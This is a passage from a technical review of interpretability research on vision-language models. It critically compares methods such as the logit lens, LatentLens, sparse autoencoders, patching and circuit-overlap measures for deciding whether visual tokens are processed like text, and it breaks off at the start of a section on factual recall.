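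LatentLens, a method from Krojer and colleagues, compares visual tokens with the vectors that the backbone computes for words in real sentences. The word "bank" has one row in the input table, but after a few layers it has different vectors in sentences about rivers and about money. They ran 2.99 million short picture descriptions through each backbone and stored word vectors from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary token at each layer. For a patch of a church tower, the closest stored vector might be the one for "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

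### Vocabulary words in the late layers

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5, using 170 photographs, each containing a fairly large object. An average of 23.7 per cent of the object's patches decoded to the name of its class at the layer where the lens worked best for that photograph. That layer was late, on average 25.7 of 33. In a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5 per cent, also at a late layer.

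Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises these percentages, but the criterion is strict. Patches of a patterned sweater decoded to "diam" and "cross", apparently for its diamonds and crosses, and such details do not count as the name of the object.

Visual tokens became more readable with depth, but some of that trend comes from the logit lens itself. Vectors in late layers are closer to the form that the output matrix was trained to decode, whether the input was a picture or a sentence. The layer where the logit lens works best is therefore a poor guide to when a visual token acquired its meaning.

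Neo and colleagues also tested which visual tokens LLaVA-1.5 needs to identify an object. They replaced some of the tokens entering the backbone with an average visual token and counted how often the model then failed on an object it had previously identified.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Object missing from description | Wrong on yes-or-no question | Wrong on open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
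| The object's own | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's own and adjacent ones | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Those with the highest attribution scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The study's main result, a drop of over 70 per cent in identification, requires removing the adjacent tokens as well as the object's own. Neo and colleagues selected 4,318 images, but the sample behind this result looks small, since their LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions fit a sample of about 40 (71.79 per cent is 28 out of 39). A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed a similar pattern, with an 83 per cent drop in descriptions.

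The ablation shows that information about an object enters the backbone concentrated around the object's location. It does not show that the words decoded with the logit lens matter to the model, because replacing a token removes everything in it, readable or not, long before the layers where the lens works. One observation suggests that some readable words have no effect on the output. In a picture of apples, some background patches decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the apples. Ablating those tokens left the model's description unchanged, and the numbers still appeared in the lens.

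### Words from real sentences

For their main test of LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues built nine models by pairing each of three backbones (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They froze the backbones and encoders and trained only a small connector network, using captions. They then added six finished VLMs, most with backbones that their developers had trained on images.

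GPT-5 was used to decide whether each visual token was interpretable, given the image with the patch marked and the five words closest to the token. The token passed if at least one of those words named something visible in the patch, expressed a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the image. Averaged over the 15 models and all the layers tested, 68 per cent of visual tokens passed with LatentLens, 32 per cent with the embedding lens, and 24 per cent with the logit lens.

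The embedding lens did much better on some backbones than the GPT-J result would suggest. With OLMo, 34 to 62 per cent of visual tokens counted as interpretable from the input layer onward, while with Qwen2 fewer than 20 per cent did. So the finding that visual tokens enter the backbone as gibberish depended partly on the particular model and scoring method used.

DINOv2 was trained on images alone, yet its visual tokens were about as readable as those from the two encoders trained with text. Models that used DINOv2 wrote much worse captions, scoring around 4.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.8 for models that used the other two. A patch's token can evidently resemble a sensible word without giving the backbone enough information to write a good description.

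### How easily a visual token passes

Any nearest-neighbour method returns text for every vector, even a meaningless one, and a lenient judge can connect most pictures to one of five words. Krojer and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts with their own on 1,020 cases. The verdicts matched 84.4 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 therefore applied the criterion much as the researchers did, but the criterion itself may still be too easy to meet.

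Variations on one of the models, OLMo with CLIP, give a better idea of how easy it is:

| Version of the model | Tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| Standard, with a frozen backbone | 72% |
| Connector reduced to a single matrix | 72% |
| Backbone trained as well | 78% |
| Connector after 100 of 12,000 training steps | 12% |
| Trained only to answer whether an object is at the top or bottom | 38% |

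The barely trained connector is the most reassuring control. Only 12 per cent of its tokens passed with the same judge and the same stock of picture descriptions, so LatentLens does not make arbitrary vectors look meaningful. The result for the model that only had to answer "top" or "bottom" is more worrying. Its visual tokens shared no neighbours with those of the captioning model, and the ones that passed matched the same few general words, such as "background" and "outside". Words that suit almost any photograph can apparently raise the score to 38 per cent, above the average for either of the older lenses.

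A stricter control would give the judge the five words for a patch from a different photograph, which would keep the same mix of common picture words and remove only their connection to the image. LatentLens also has an advantage because its stock of descriptions limits it to words that people wrote about pictures, while the other lenses often return punctuation or fragments of computer code. LatentLens is probably still the better tool, given the result for the barely trained connector, but the true share of meaningful tokens is likely below 68 per cent.

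The particular words are not very stable either. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the connector from a different random start, only about half of each token's five closest words stayed the same, although the new words had similar meanings.

A November 2026 update traced low scores in three of the finished VLMs to "hub neighbours", a few text vectors that were closest to most visual tokens whatever the image showed. Rescaling every dimension of the vectors, with separate statistics for images and text, removed the hubs and brought the scores to roughly 50 to 80 per cent across the layers. The correction makes the lens more informative, but it also removes any constant difference between image and text vectors, which is still present in the vectors the backbone processes.

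### Visual tokens at the input resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens stores word vectors from several layers, so it can also show which stage of text processing a visual token most resembles. In most of the models, visual tokens at the input were closest to words from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than to words at the input, as one would expect. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. They also found it in all six finished VLMs, although in Qwen2-VL the leap was only to layer 4.

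A word's input vector carries no information about its sentence, and the early layers add that context. A visual token effectively starts with its context, because an image encoder has already related each patch to the rest of the picture. In the frozen models, visual tokens also changed little as they passed through the layers. Their cosine similarity to their starting vectors often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

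If this reading is right, a connector can succeed by producing vectors of a kind that the middle layers already handle, leaving little for the early layers to add. Experiments that let images skip early layers support this. But vector length may be a simpler explanation for why visual tokens change little. Their vectors were often ten to a hundred times as long as those of text tokens, so adding a layer's output of ordinary size barely changes their direction. The early layers could be computing something about the image whose effect on cosine similarity is too small to notice.

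Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Images like Texts*, describe more of a progression. They decoded images into maps of text tokens and found that the shallow layers of VLMs recognise attributes, while the deeper layers determine what the object is. LatentLens offers limited support for this. Colour words made up 5 to 6 per cent of the neighbours in early layers and about 3 per cent in late ones, but the share of words naming something visible in the patch stayed nearly constant.

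### Text features that describe images

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on text to test whether a visual token is built from the same features as text. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, using a frozen CLIP encoder connected to a frozen Gemma-2-2B by a single trained matrix. Because Gemma's weights never changed, the SAEs already published for its text processing fitted it exactly. The resulting vision-language model was usable but weak, scoring 39.6 per cent on GQA, a test of questions about images, against 62.0 per cent for LLaVA-1.5.

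Their basic measure was reconstruction error, the average squared distance at each layer $l$ between a visual token $v_i$ and the SAE's copy of it:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert v_i - \mathrm{SAE}_l(v_i) \rVert^2$$

They also measured the share of the dictionary's features that were active. A vector that suits the dictionary needs only a few features, whereas an unfamiliar one may activate many and still be reconstructed poorly. For comparison, they gave the backbone the same information as text.

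A low SAE error shows that a visual token resembles text, but not that it has the right meaning. To check the meaning, Venhoff and colleagues took the three most active features across an image's visual tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of the features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image. They first excluded features that were active on more than 5 per cent of images or 0.5 per cent of the text data, which would remove many of the general concepts that helped tokens pass the LatentLens test.

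Around layer 18 of 26, error and the number of active features fell, and the descriptions began to match the images. The low match rate in earlier layers shows that GPT-4o did not label every description a match.

The description of an SAE feature summarises the text on which the feature is active. If a feature described as being about dogs is also active on a photograph of a dog, that is evidence of its role in both text and images, which the study of GPT-J's horse neuron lacked. In a frozen backbone, the feature existed before any visual training, so this is reuse at the level of features, at least for images where the match is genuine. It does not show what later layers do with the feature.

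However, the result depends on the backbone. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same late convergence in Gemma-2, but in LLaMA-3.1-8B the visual tokens never came to fit the text SAEs. Yet Krojer and colleagues easily found words for visual tokens in the closely related LLaMA3-8B. Vector length might explain the disagreement. Squared error grows with the square of a vector's length, while cosine similarity does not depend on length, and LLaMA3 had some of the longest visual token vectors in the LatentLens study.

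A matching feature may also be active in the wrong place. Kravets and colleagues measured how often the visual token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay within the object's outline box. In Gemma-2-2B, it did so 93 per cent of the time with DINOv2 as the encoder but only 20 per cent with CLIP. The feature for "cat" could be most active on a patch of background. A feature's description can therefore match the whole picture, as Venhoff and colleagues required, without showing what an individual visual token stands for.

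### Early or late

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* that images and text align from the first layer, not only in later ones. They took the vector for a written concept, such as "Jupiter", at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until the image's vector at that layer pointed in the same direction. Then they asked GPT-5 what the picture showed. Pixels can easily be tuned to fool one network, so asking a different network is a sensible test of whether the image really depicts the concept.

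At layer 1, when the question named the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the images for animals and activities and over 70 per cent of those for seasons. Guessing among the four seasons would be right about a quarter of the time. When the question didn't name the category, only animals were reliably recognisable. Images for famous people failed at every layer, but a failure means little because the search for a suitable image may have gone wrong.

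Recognition also collapsed in Gemma's middle layers, but not in the middle layers of a second model, InternVL 3 8B. Images and text would have to align at layer 1, diverge at layer 15 and partly realign by layer 25, which is hard to explain. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that their method interacts with Gemma's middle layers. Gemma 3's backbone had also been trained on images, so even a firm result at layer 1 could reflect that training.

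Findings that visual tokens are aligned from layer one conflict less than they seem to with findings that they are aligned from layer 18, because the two rely on different tests. The logit lens measures whether a visual token is close to the form of an output word, and the SAE error measures whether it has the usual make-up of text at that same layer. A token can fail both tests in the early layers and still point towards the right concept, which is all that LatentLens and the synthesised images require.

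### The semantic hub

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) offers the most ambitious account of these resemblances. It proposes that a language model converts different kinds of input, including foreign languages, computer code and images, into one shared space in its middle layers, and that words of the model's main language can label that space. The name comes from a theory that the human brain has a hub linking what we see, hear and read.

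The hypothesis requires an image's vector to be closer to its own caption's vector than to an unrelated caption's. Wu and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 photographs in LLaVA and in Chameleon, a model trained on images and text together. They also gave LLaVA plain patches of red, green, blue or black. In the middle layers, the logit lens returned the right colour word from the whole vocabulary up to about 20 per cent of the time. For ordinary photographs, they compared the correct label for each patch with a randomly chosen one. LLaVA's visual tokens clearly favoured the correct label. Chameleon's favoured it at only one layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

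Comparisons with mismatched captions and labels are good controls because they rule out the possibility that the tokens merely resemble picture words in general. But they still measure only resemblance, and two inputs can have similar vectors in the middle layers even if different attention heads process them.

### From readable to used

Patching can show whether the model uses a visual token at the layer where a lens reads it. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) patched one layer at a time, replacing all of an image's visual tokens with those from another image.

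When Qwen3-VL-4B had to name an object, patching in visual tokens from a second image changed the answer to match that image, even in late layers, while patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. So for this task the model takes its answer from visual tokens in the late layers, where the logit lens works best. For questions about where one object lies relative to another, the information moved to the question's tokens in the middle layers. Patching the visual tokens after that changed nothing, so any words a lens finds in them in later layers no longer affect the answer.

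Salazar and colleagues also found that a model can switch routes when an experimenter blocks one. This may explain why LLaVA-1.5 kept 67 per cent of its performance when Neo and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to an object's visual tokens and their neighbours at every layer. The information may have travelled through the question instead.

Patching replaces a whole vector, so it cannot show whether the part that resembles a word is the part that matters. Steering tests this more directly by adding a chosen direction to the visual tokens. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) steered LLaVA-NeXT, whose backbone had been trained on images. The researchers averaged the vectors for pictures of each of two kinds of object, then added the difference between the two averages to every visual token. This worked well, and the model described hay bales on a farm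 as a picnic scene when steered towards "pizza".

They then tried two sets of directions taken from text. One came from the output matrix, which supplies the logit lens's reference vectors. The other came from the model's internal vectors for the objects' names, which are close to what LatentLens uses. Neither steered the model better than random directions did. At least in this model, the directions that make visual tokens readable as text are not the ones that control what the model says about the image.

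Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Chameleon. They gave it images with two colours and, at the patches of one colour, replaced the model's vectors with a direction built from the word for a third. They counted a success only if Chameleon then named the new colour and still named the untouched one, so prompting the model with a word would not be enough. The intervention succeeded in over 80 per cent of 48 cases at the best layers. Text directions therefore worked in Chameleon even though its visual tokens were barely readable as text, while they failed in a model from a family whose tokens are fairly readable. Chameleon had no text-only stage, so we can't infer from its shared directions what a text backbone brings to images.

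The best evidence on that point comes from Kravets and colleagues, who kept their backbones frozen. They added the SAE's reconstruction error to the connector's training objective so that it would produce visual tokens that text features could describe. The share of images with a matching feature more than tripled. Subtracting an object's text feature from its patches could then remove the object from the model's description, and adding another feature could replace it, while the rest of the scene stayed intact. So a backbone trained only on text can respond to its own text features at the position of an image patch. An ordinary connector is trained without this added term, and with LLaMA-3.1-8B it produced a working VLM without fitting the text features at all.

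## The same task posed as a picture and as text

A visual token can resemble a word even if the model processes the two differently. Researchers can check for such differences by asking a VLM the same question about a picture and about a text with the same content, then finding which heads and neurons each answer depends on. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this for five tasks in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. They wanted to explain why VLMs usually do better on the text version, but their comparison also measures how much the components used for pictures and text overlap.

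### Five tasks in two forms

In the counting task, the text is a list of seven objects, such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree", and the picture shows a similar collection. The model must count the trees. The arithmetic task is a calculation with two-digit numbers, given as text or printed in black on a white image. In spatial ordering, four coloured objects stand in a row and the model identifies the colour of one of them, such as the third from the left. For factual recall, the prompt names or shows an athlete, a musician or a landmark, and the model gives the sport, the instrument or the country. For sentiment analysis, the model classifies a scene, given as a caption or a picture, as happy, sad or neutral.

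Nikankin and colleagues threw out pictures that gave the answer away, such as a basketball player holding a ball. They kept only prompts with one-word answers, and gave all the prompts for a task the same layout, so that a given position always held the same kind of token. These are the accuracies of the three VLMs they tested, with text first and images second:

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
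|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 79% / 71% | 49% / 66% | 89% / 73% |
| Arithmetic | 99% / 68% | 26% / 23% | 99% / 88% |
| Spatial ordering | 87% / 74% | 77% / 81% | 76% / 46% |
| Factual recall | 74% / 68% | 83% / 45% | 81% / 67% |
| Sentiment analysis | 97% / 93% | 98% / 70% | 99% / 93% |

The models do better on the text version in 13 of the 15 pairs, and both exceptions are from Pixtral. Pixtral also gets only about a quarter of the calculations right in either form, so its arithmetic circuits are for a task it mostly fails.

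### Finding the two circuits

In this study, a component is an attention head or an MLP neuron at one token position, so the same head at two positions counts twice. That makes far too many components to ablate one at a time, so Nikankin and colleagues used attribution patching with integrated gradients to estimate each one's importance. The method comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

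The method pairs each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer, for example a picture with three trees instead of two. The logit difference, $LD$, is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual one. The score of component $u$ is

$$E(u) = \left| (a'_u - a_u)\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial\, LD_i}{\partial a_u} \right|$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the component's values on the original and the counterfactual prompt, and $LD_i$ is the logit difference when the model runs on the $i$-th of $k = 5$ blends of the two prompts' input vectors. The attribution score for GPT-J's neurons used the slope at a single point. That slope can be near zero even where a larger change in the component would alter the answer. Averaging over several blends makes the score less likely to be misleadingly small in such cases.

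The result is still an estimate. On one grammatical task in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits chosen by actual patching quickly recovered over 80 per cent of the model's performance, while those chosen with integrated gradients levelled off at about 60 per cent when the score was based on the logit difference.

After averaging the scores over many prompts, Nikankin and colleagues kept the top few per cent of components as the circuit. They then tested it on prompts they had held back. Every component outside the circuit received its value from a counterfactual prompt, and they measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived. This measure is called faithfulness:

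$$F = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{none}}}{LD_{\text{full}} - LD_{\text{none}}}$$

If the right answer's logit exceeds the alternative's by 10 in the full model, by 2 with every component ablated, and by 8.4 with the circuit alone, then faithfulness is (8.4 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 80 per cent. For each task and form, they used the smallest circuit they found with faithfulness above 80 per cent.

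In the paper, text circuits contain a reported average of 7 per cent of all components and image circuits 15 per cent, although the sizes listed for individual tasks average nearer 5 and 13. Image circuits should be larger, because an image fills more token positions than a short text. But eight of the 30 circuits contain exactly 20 per cent of the components and none falls between 10 and 20, which suggests the search skipped those sizes. Pixtral's circuit for recalling facts from images reaches 95 per cent faithfulness, so it probably includes some unimportant components.

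### How much the circuits overlap

Information in a prompt must travel from the picture or text, through the question, to the last token, where the model answers. Nikankin and colleagues therefore split each circuit into parts at the data positions (the image or the text about the scene), the query positions (the question) and the answer position. The question is almost identical in both forms, so its positions are easy to match. No word corresponds to a particular image patch, so at the data positions they compared only which heads and neurons appeared, regardless of position.

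They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Large circuits overlap more by chance, so they drew random circuits of the same sizes and rescaled:

$$\text{NIoU} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

A normalised score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits. Suppose two random circuits contain 7 and 15 per cent of the components. On average they share 0.07 × 0.15, or about 1 per cent of all components, and together they cover about 21 per cent, so their IoU is about 0.05. A normalised score of 0.12 then corresponds to a raw IoU of 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.95, or about 0.16.

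Across models and tasks, the normalised overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12 per cent on average at the query positions and 38 per cent at the answer position. Nikankin and colleagues report an overall average of 18 per cent and conclude that the two circuits are largely separate.

These percentages are not the shares of components that the circuits have in common. In the example above, a normalised score of 0.12 would mean that 44 per cent of the smaller circuit's components were also in the larger one, compared with 15 per cent by chance. If both circuits contained 11 per cent of the components, the same score would mean that they shared 29 per cent of their components, and a score of 0.38 would mean that they shared 59 per cent.

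Unequal circuit sizes also cap the overlap score. If a 7 per cent circuit lay entirely inside a 15 per cent one, the normalised overlap would be only 0.44. This cap may matter less at the query and answer positions, since much of the size difference probably comes from the image itself. Even so, the 38 per cent overlap at the answer position is substantial. The near-zero score at the data positions is the clearest sign that the circuits are separate, but it means that they overlap about as much as chance would predict, so some components may still appear in both.

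### Swapping parts between the circuits

Two different sets of components can perform the same function, so Nikankin and colleagues tested whether parts of the image and text circuits for a task were interchangeable. They replaced the query part of the text circuit with the query part of the image circuit, ran this hybrid on text prompts and measured its faithfulness. They also made the swap in the other direction, repeated both swaps for the data and answer parts, and compared each hybrid with one that had random components in place of the swapped-in part.

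The query and answer parts could be swapped between the picture and text versions of the task with little loss of faithfulness. So the components that matter most for questions about pictures can also handle questions about text, even though a different set normally scores highest on text. The model seems to have several components that can do each job. The low overlap at the query positions may therefore reflect which of them happened to score highest, and it gives little reason to think that the model has query components reserved for images.

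Swapping the data components reduced faithfulness to the level of random components. If visual training built something new, the data positions are a likely place for it, because the model first processes the picture there. But the test is harsher at these positions because patches and words do not correspond, so the researchers had to activate the swapped components at every data position, including positions where they had not mattered before. A data component that fails on a typed list of objects might also still do well on another kind of text.

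### Moving late vectors to early layers

Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the accuracy gap arises at the data positions. For each visual token, they found the highest cosine similarity to any token of the matching text at the same layer, then averaged these values over the image. The similarity rose with depth, but mostly after the question's tokens had collected information from the image. If visual tokens resemble text too late, the model might do better if it had their later-layer vectors from the start.

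Their intervention, back-patching, runs the model twice. The first run saves the vectors of all the visual tokens at a late layer or a few adjacent ones. The second run inserts them at earlier layers and then continues as usual. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) notes that researchers had already used the method on text-only models, for questions that require two steps of recall.

Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32 per cent of the gap with text. The largest gain was 17.8 points, for Pixtral on sentiment, and without it the average would be about 3.7. Factual recall gained least, between 0.3 and 2.4 points, perhaps because the model also has to identify the person or place at the query positions. On VQAv2, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points.

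These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each model and task. The best pairs also varied considerably. Counting in Gemma-3 improved most when vectors moved from layer 36 to layer 5, while arithmetic in Qwen2-VL improved most when they moved from layer 11 to layer 7, and layer 11 is not late in a 28-layer model.

The visual tokens also pass through some layers twice, so the extra computation could explain the improvement. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, which also adds computation, though these prompts are already text. Back-patching helped more with images than with text in about 79 per cent of the comparisons. This supports their explanation, but not very strongly, because in five of the 15 pairs the models already answered over 97 per cent of the text prompts correctly and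 had almost no room to improve. When back-patching was repeated several times in a row, accuracy nearly always fell, so adding computation does not help indefinitely.

A newer experiment, in *Process then Retrieve* (2026), casts doubt on the idea that visual tokens are ready too late. It patches visual tokens in the opposite direction, from early layers to later ones. In Qwen2-VL-2B, one such patch raised the logit under study from 12.84 to 16.35 and reduced the model's loss, a measure of error, from 12.26 to 9.77. The same patch with text tokens raised the loss to 76.71. Visual tokens from early layers therefore seem usable without the processing in between, whereas text tokens are not. The loss was high even before the patch, so the contrast with text is more informative than the improvement.

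The measure of alignment may also understate how closely visual tokens resemble text. Nikankin and colleagues compared images and text at the same layer, but Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the backbone usually resemble text from its middle layers. A comparison at layer 1 would miss that resemblance. Back-patching clearly helps somewhat, but it is less clear that it helps by making the image more like text.

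### What separation shows about construction

These experiments measure cross-modal overlap but not preservation, because none of them compares a VLM with its text-only backbone. The developers of Qwen2-VL started from a finished language model, so the comparison would have been possible for at least one of the three.

Gemma-3 provides some evidence against taking the separation as a sign of new circuitry. Nikankin and colleagues describe its language model as trained on images from the start, so there was no finished text model for visual training to adapt. The report they cite is about its predecessor, Gemma 2, so this claim rests on their own description. Gemma-3's circuits for images and text also separate. Separation therefore need not come from adapting a text model and could come from the difference between the two kinds of input. Qwen2-VL's circuits might still have separated for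 another reason.

Gemma-3 also shows that similar representations are weak evidence that the picture and text versions of a task use the same components. Its visual tokens are closely aligned with the matching text through most of the layers, yet the overlap in components at the data positions is about as low as in the other two models.

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger claim for separation, that counting in images and counting in text use two sub-programs with no shared counting circuit. In 73.58 per cent of cases, the attention heads most critical for counting objects in an image did not overlap with those for counting in text. The behaviour fits this interpretation, since accuracy on images collapsed beyond five objects and was close to zero by 15, while accuracy on text stayed above 50 per cent. But which heads are classed as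 critical depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses, and two short lists can easily have no heads in common. The same figure for two ways of counting in text would help show whether 73.58 per cent is high.

### What an overlap score depends on

A low score is informative only if the same method gives a high score when the mechanism is the same. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested something close to this on five text models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each prompt, they took the top 10 per cent of components as its circuit. They then measured the share of that circuit made up of components that appeared in at least half of the task's circuits.

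The median was 88.6 per cent when the components were whole attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 3.9 per cent when they were single neurons. Two prompts that differed only in their numbers could therefore have nearly separate neuron circuits. The larger components recurred reliably, but also in other tasks. The circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, and ablating another task's circuit hurt accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own.

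Nikankin and colleagues measured overlap separately for whole heads and single neurons, then averaged the two scores. Their neuron score could be low even without any difference between pictures and text. This problem may be smaller than 3.9 per cent suggests, because they averaged each neuron's importance over many prompts before choosing a circuit, which should make the choice more stable. Their head score can't easily be compared with Li and Subramani's results, where much of the overlap comes from whole MLP layers. In one model, these layers made up 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks.

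Li and Subramani also found circuits with a second attribution method. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits had an IoU of only 0.23 with the larger components and 0.16 with neurons, so changing the method can change a circuit more than changing the task does.

A faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism, so high faithfulness does not solve the problem. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, but 15 per cent of its connections came only from the addition circuit and 55 per cent only from the box circuit. Nikankin and colleagues' factual recall prompts mix questions about sports, instruments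 and countries, so their circuits for that task could also contain more than one mechanism.

Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two circuits are interchangeable. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for several text tasks in GPT-2 small, including naming the country of a given capital and naming the category of a given thing. The circuits for these two tasks had a component IoU of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61 per cent of the performance on capitals, but the capital circuit recovered only 20 per cent of the performance on categories. The circuits for two versions of a number task had an overlap of 0.64, and each was highly faithful when tested on the other version. These results are a good reason to give Nikankin and colleagues' swap test more weight than their overlap scores.

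The overlap between circuits for different text tasks varies widely. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium works out who received a gift with how it recalls the colour of an object mentioned earlier. They found that 25 of the 32 most important attention heads, or 78 per cent, were the same. Both tasks involve choosing one item from a list and copying it, which the model evidently does with much the same heads. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) gives IoUs of mostly 0.20 to 0.30 for circuits that perform different operations on strings of characters, and 0.36 to 0.42 for closely related operations such as reversing and swapping. By these standards, the overlap between picture and text at the answer position looks like that of two related text tasks, though the measures differ.

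### Two phrasings of one text task

The most useful baseline is the circuit overlap between two text versions of the same task. If rewording a question changes the circuit as much as replacing the text with a picture does, then low overlap between picture and text is not evidence of circuitry specific to vision.

In very small models, rewording a task can change almost the whole circuit found for it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examined how GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject, using sentences built on different templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between the groups, even though a person would call it all one task. These experiments used no images.

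Rai and colleagues found less extreme differences in larger models. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four text tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants. Both circuits remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. Even in those seven, the median IoU of the circuits' connections was 0.45, compared with 0.54 in the 43 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for questions about the first and eighth objects in a list had an overlap of 0.41. The circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own questions and 0.27 on those about the eighth.

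The closest comparison uses one of the same models. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced how models rate text from 1 to 5, for example for grammaticality, then repeated the tracing with reworded prompts. One version changed only the wording of the instruction, and another also renamed the labels in the prompt, so that "Sentence:" became "Input:". They ran both versions on Gemma-3-12B, using only text.

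| What the researchers compared | Unit of the circuit | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and text, query positions (Nikankin and colleagues) | Heads and single neurons | 0.12 (normalised) |
| Picture and text, answer position (Nikankin and colleagues) | Heads and single neurons | 0.38 (normalised) |
| Reworded instruction, Gemma-3-12B (Feldhus and colleagues) | Heads and whole MLP layers | 0.62 to 0.74 |
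| Reworded instruction and new labels, Gemma-3-12B (Feldhus and colleagues) | Heads and whole MLP layers | 0.58 to 0.59 |
| The same two changes, Gemma-3-12B (Feldhus and colleagues) | Connections | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Variants of one task (Rai and colleagues) | Connections | 0.45 to 0.55 (medians) |
| Two groups of templates, GPT-2 small (Wu and colleagues) | Connections | Almost 0 |

The scores suggest that replacing text with a picture changes the circuit more than rewording does in any of the larger models, but the rows aren't directly comparable because they use different units. Nikankin and colleagues counted a component as shared only if it matched at the same position in the question, and many of their components were single neurons. Feldhus and colleagues ignored position when they compared circuits and treated each MLP layer as one component. Nikankin and colleagues' stricter criteria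 would also lower the score for two text phrasings, by an unknown amount.

Even two halves of the same data do not produce identical circuits. Feldhus and colleagues randomly split a task's prompts in half and used each half to find a circuit in Gemma-3-12B. The connections in the two circuits had an average IoU of 0.77 when the model rated sentence similarity, but only 0.35 when it rated grammaticality. Nikankin and colleagues' normalised score takes 1 as its maximum, so it counts this kind of noise as a difference between pictures and text.

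Most of a circuit can change with the wording of a question while a small part stays the same. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes circuits of 500 connections for several paraphrases of one question. Only 66 connections appeared in all of these circuits and in the circuit for the task as a whole. Requiring a connection to appear in every circuit is a much stricter test than comparing two circuits.

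Researchers find more overlap when they choose components by what they do. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked in Llama-3.1-8B for attention heads whose output decodes to a description of the task, such as "opposite" when the model has to give an antonym. On average, 73 per cent of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if a suitable word appeared among its top ten for a tenth of the prompts. They also copied the heads' average outputs into prompts that did not specify the task. Outputs from the two styles of prompt improved accuracy to a similar degree, while outputs from a related task did not. As with the query parts in Nikankin and colleagues' swap test, this result is stronger evidence for a common mechanism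 than the number of shared heads.

A fair baseline for comparing pictures with text would keep the question the same and present the data in two forms of text. For counting, one text could list seven objects and the other could mention them in a long description of a room. Running Nikankin and colleagues' method on both texts, with the same models and the same 80 per cent threshold, would measure how much their query circuits overlap. If the overlap were also only about 12 per cent, the circuits for picture and text would be no more separate than those for two texts. If it were 50 per cent, pictures would differ from text in a way that rewording cannot explain, and it would be well worth searching the text backbone for the image components.

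## Recalling facts about a person or place shown in a photograph

Factual recall is a good test of whether adapted models reuse the language model's existing circuitry for images, because researchers know a fair amount about how text models recall facts. They can check whether a photograph of a landmark triggers the same steps as its name.

### How a text model recalls a fact

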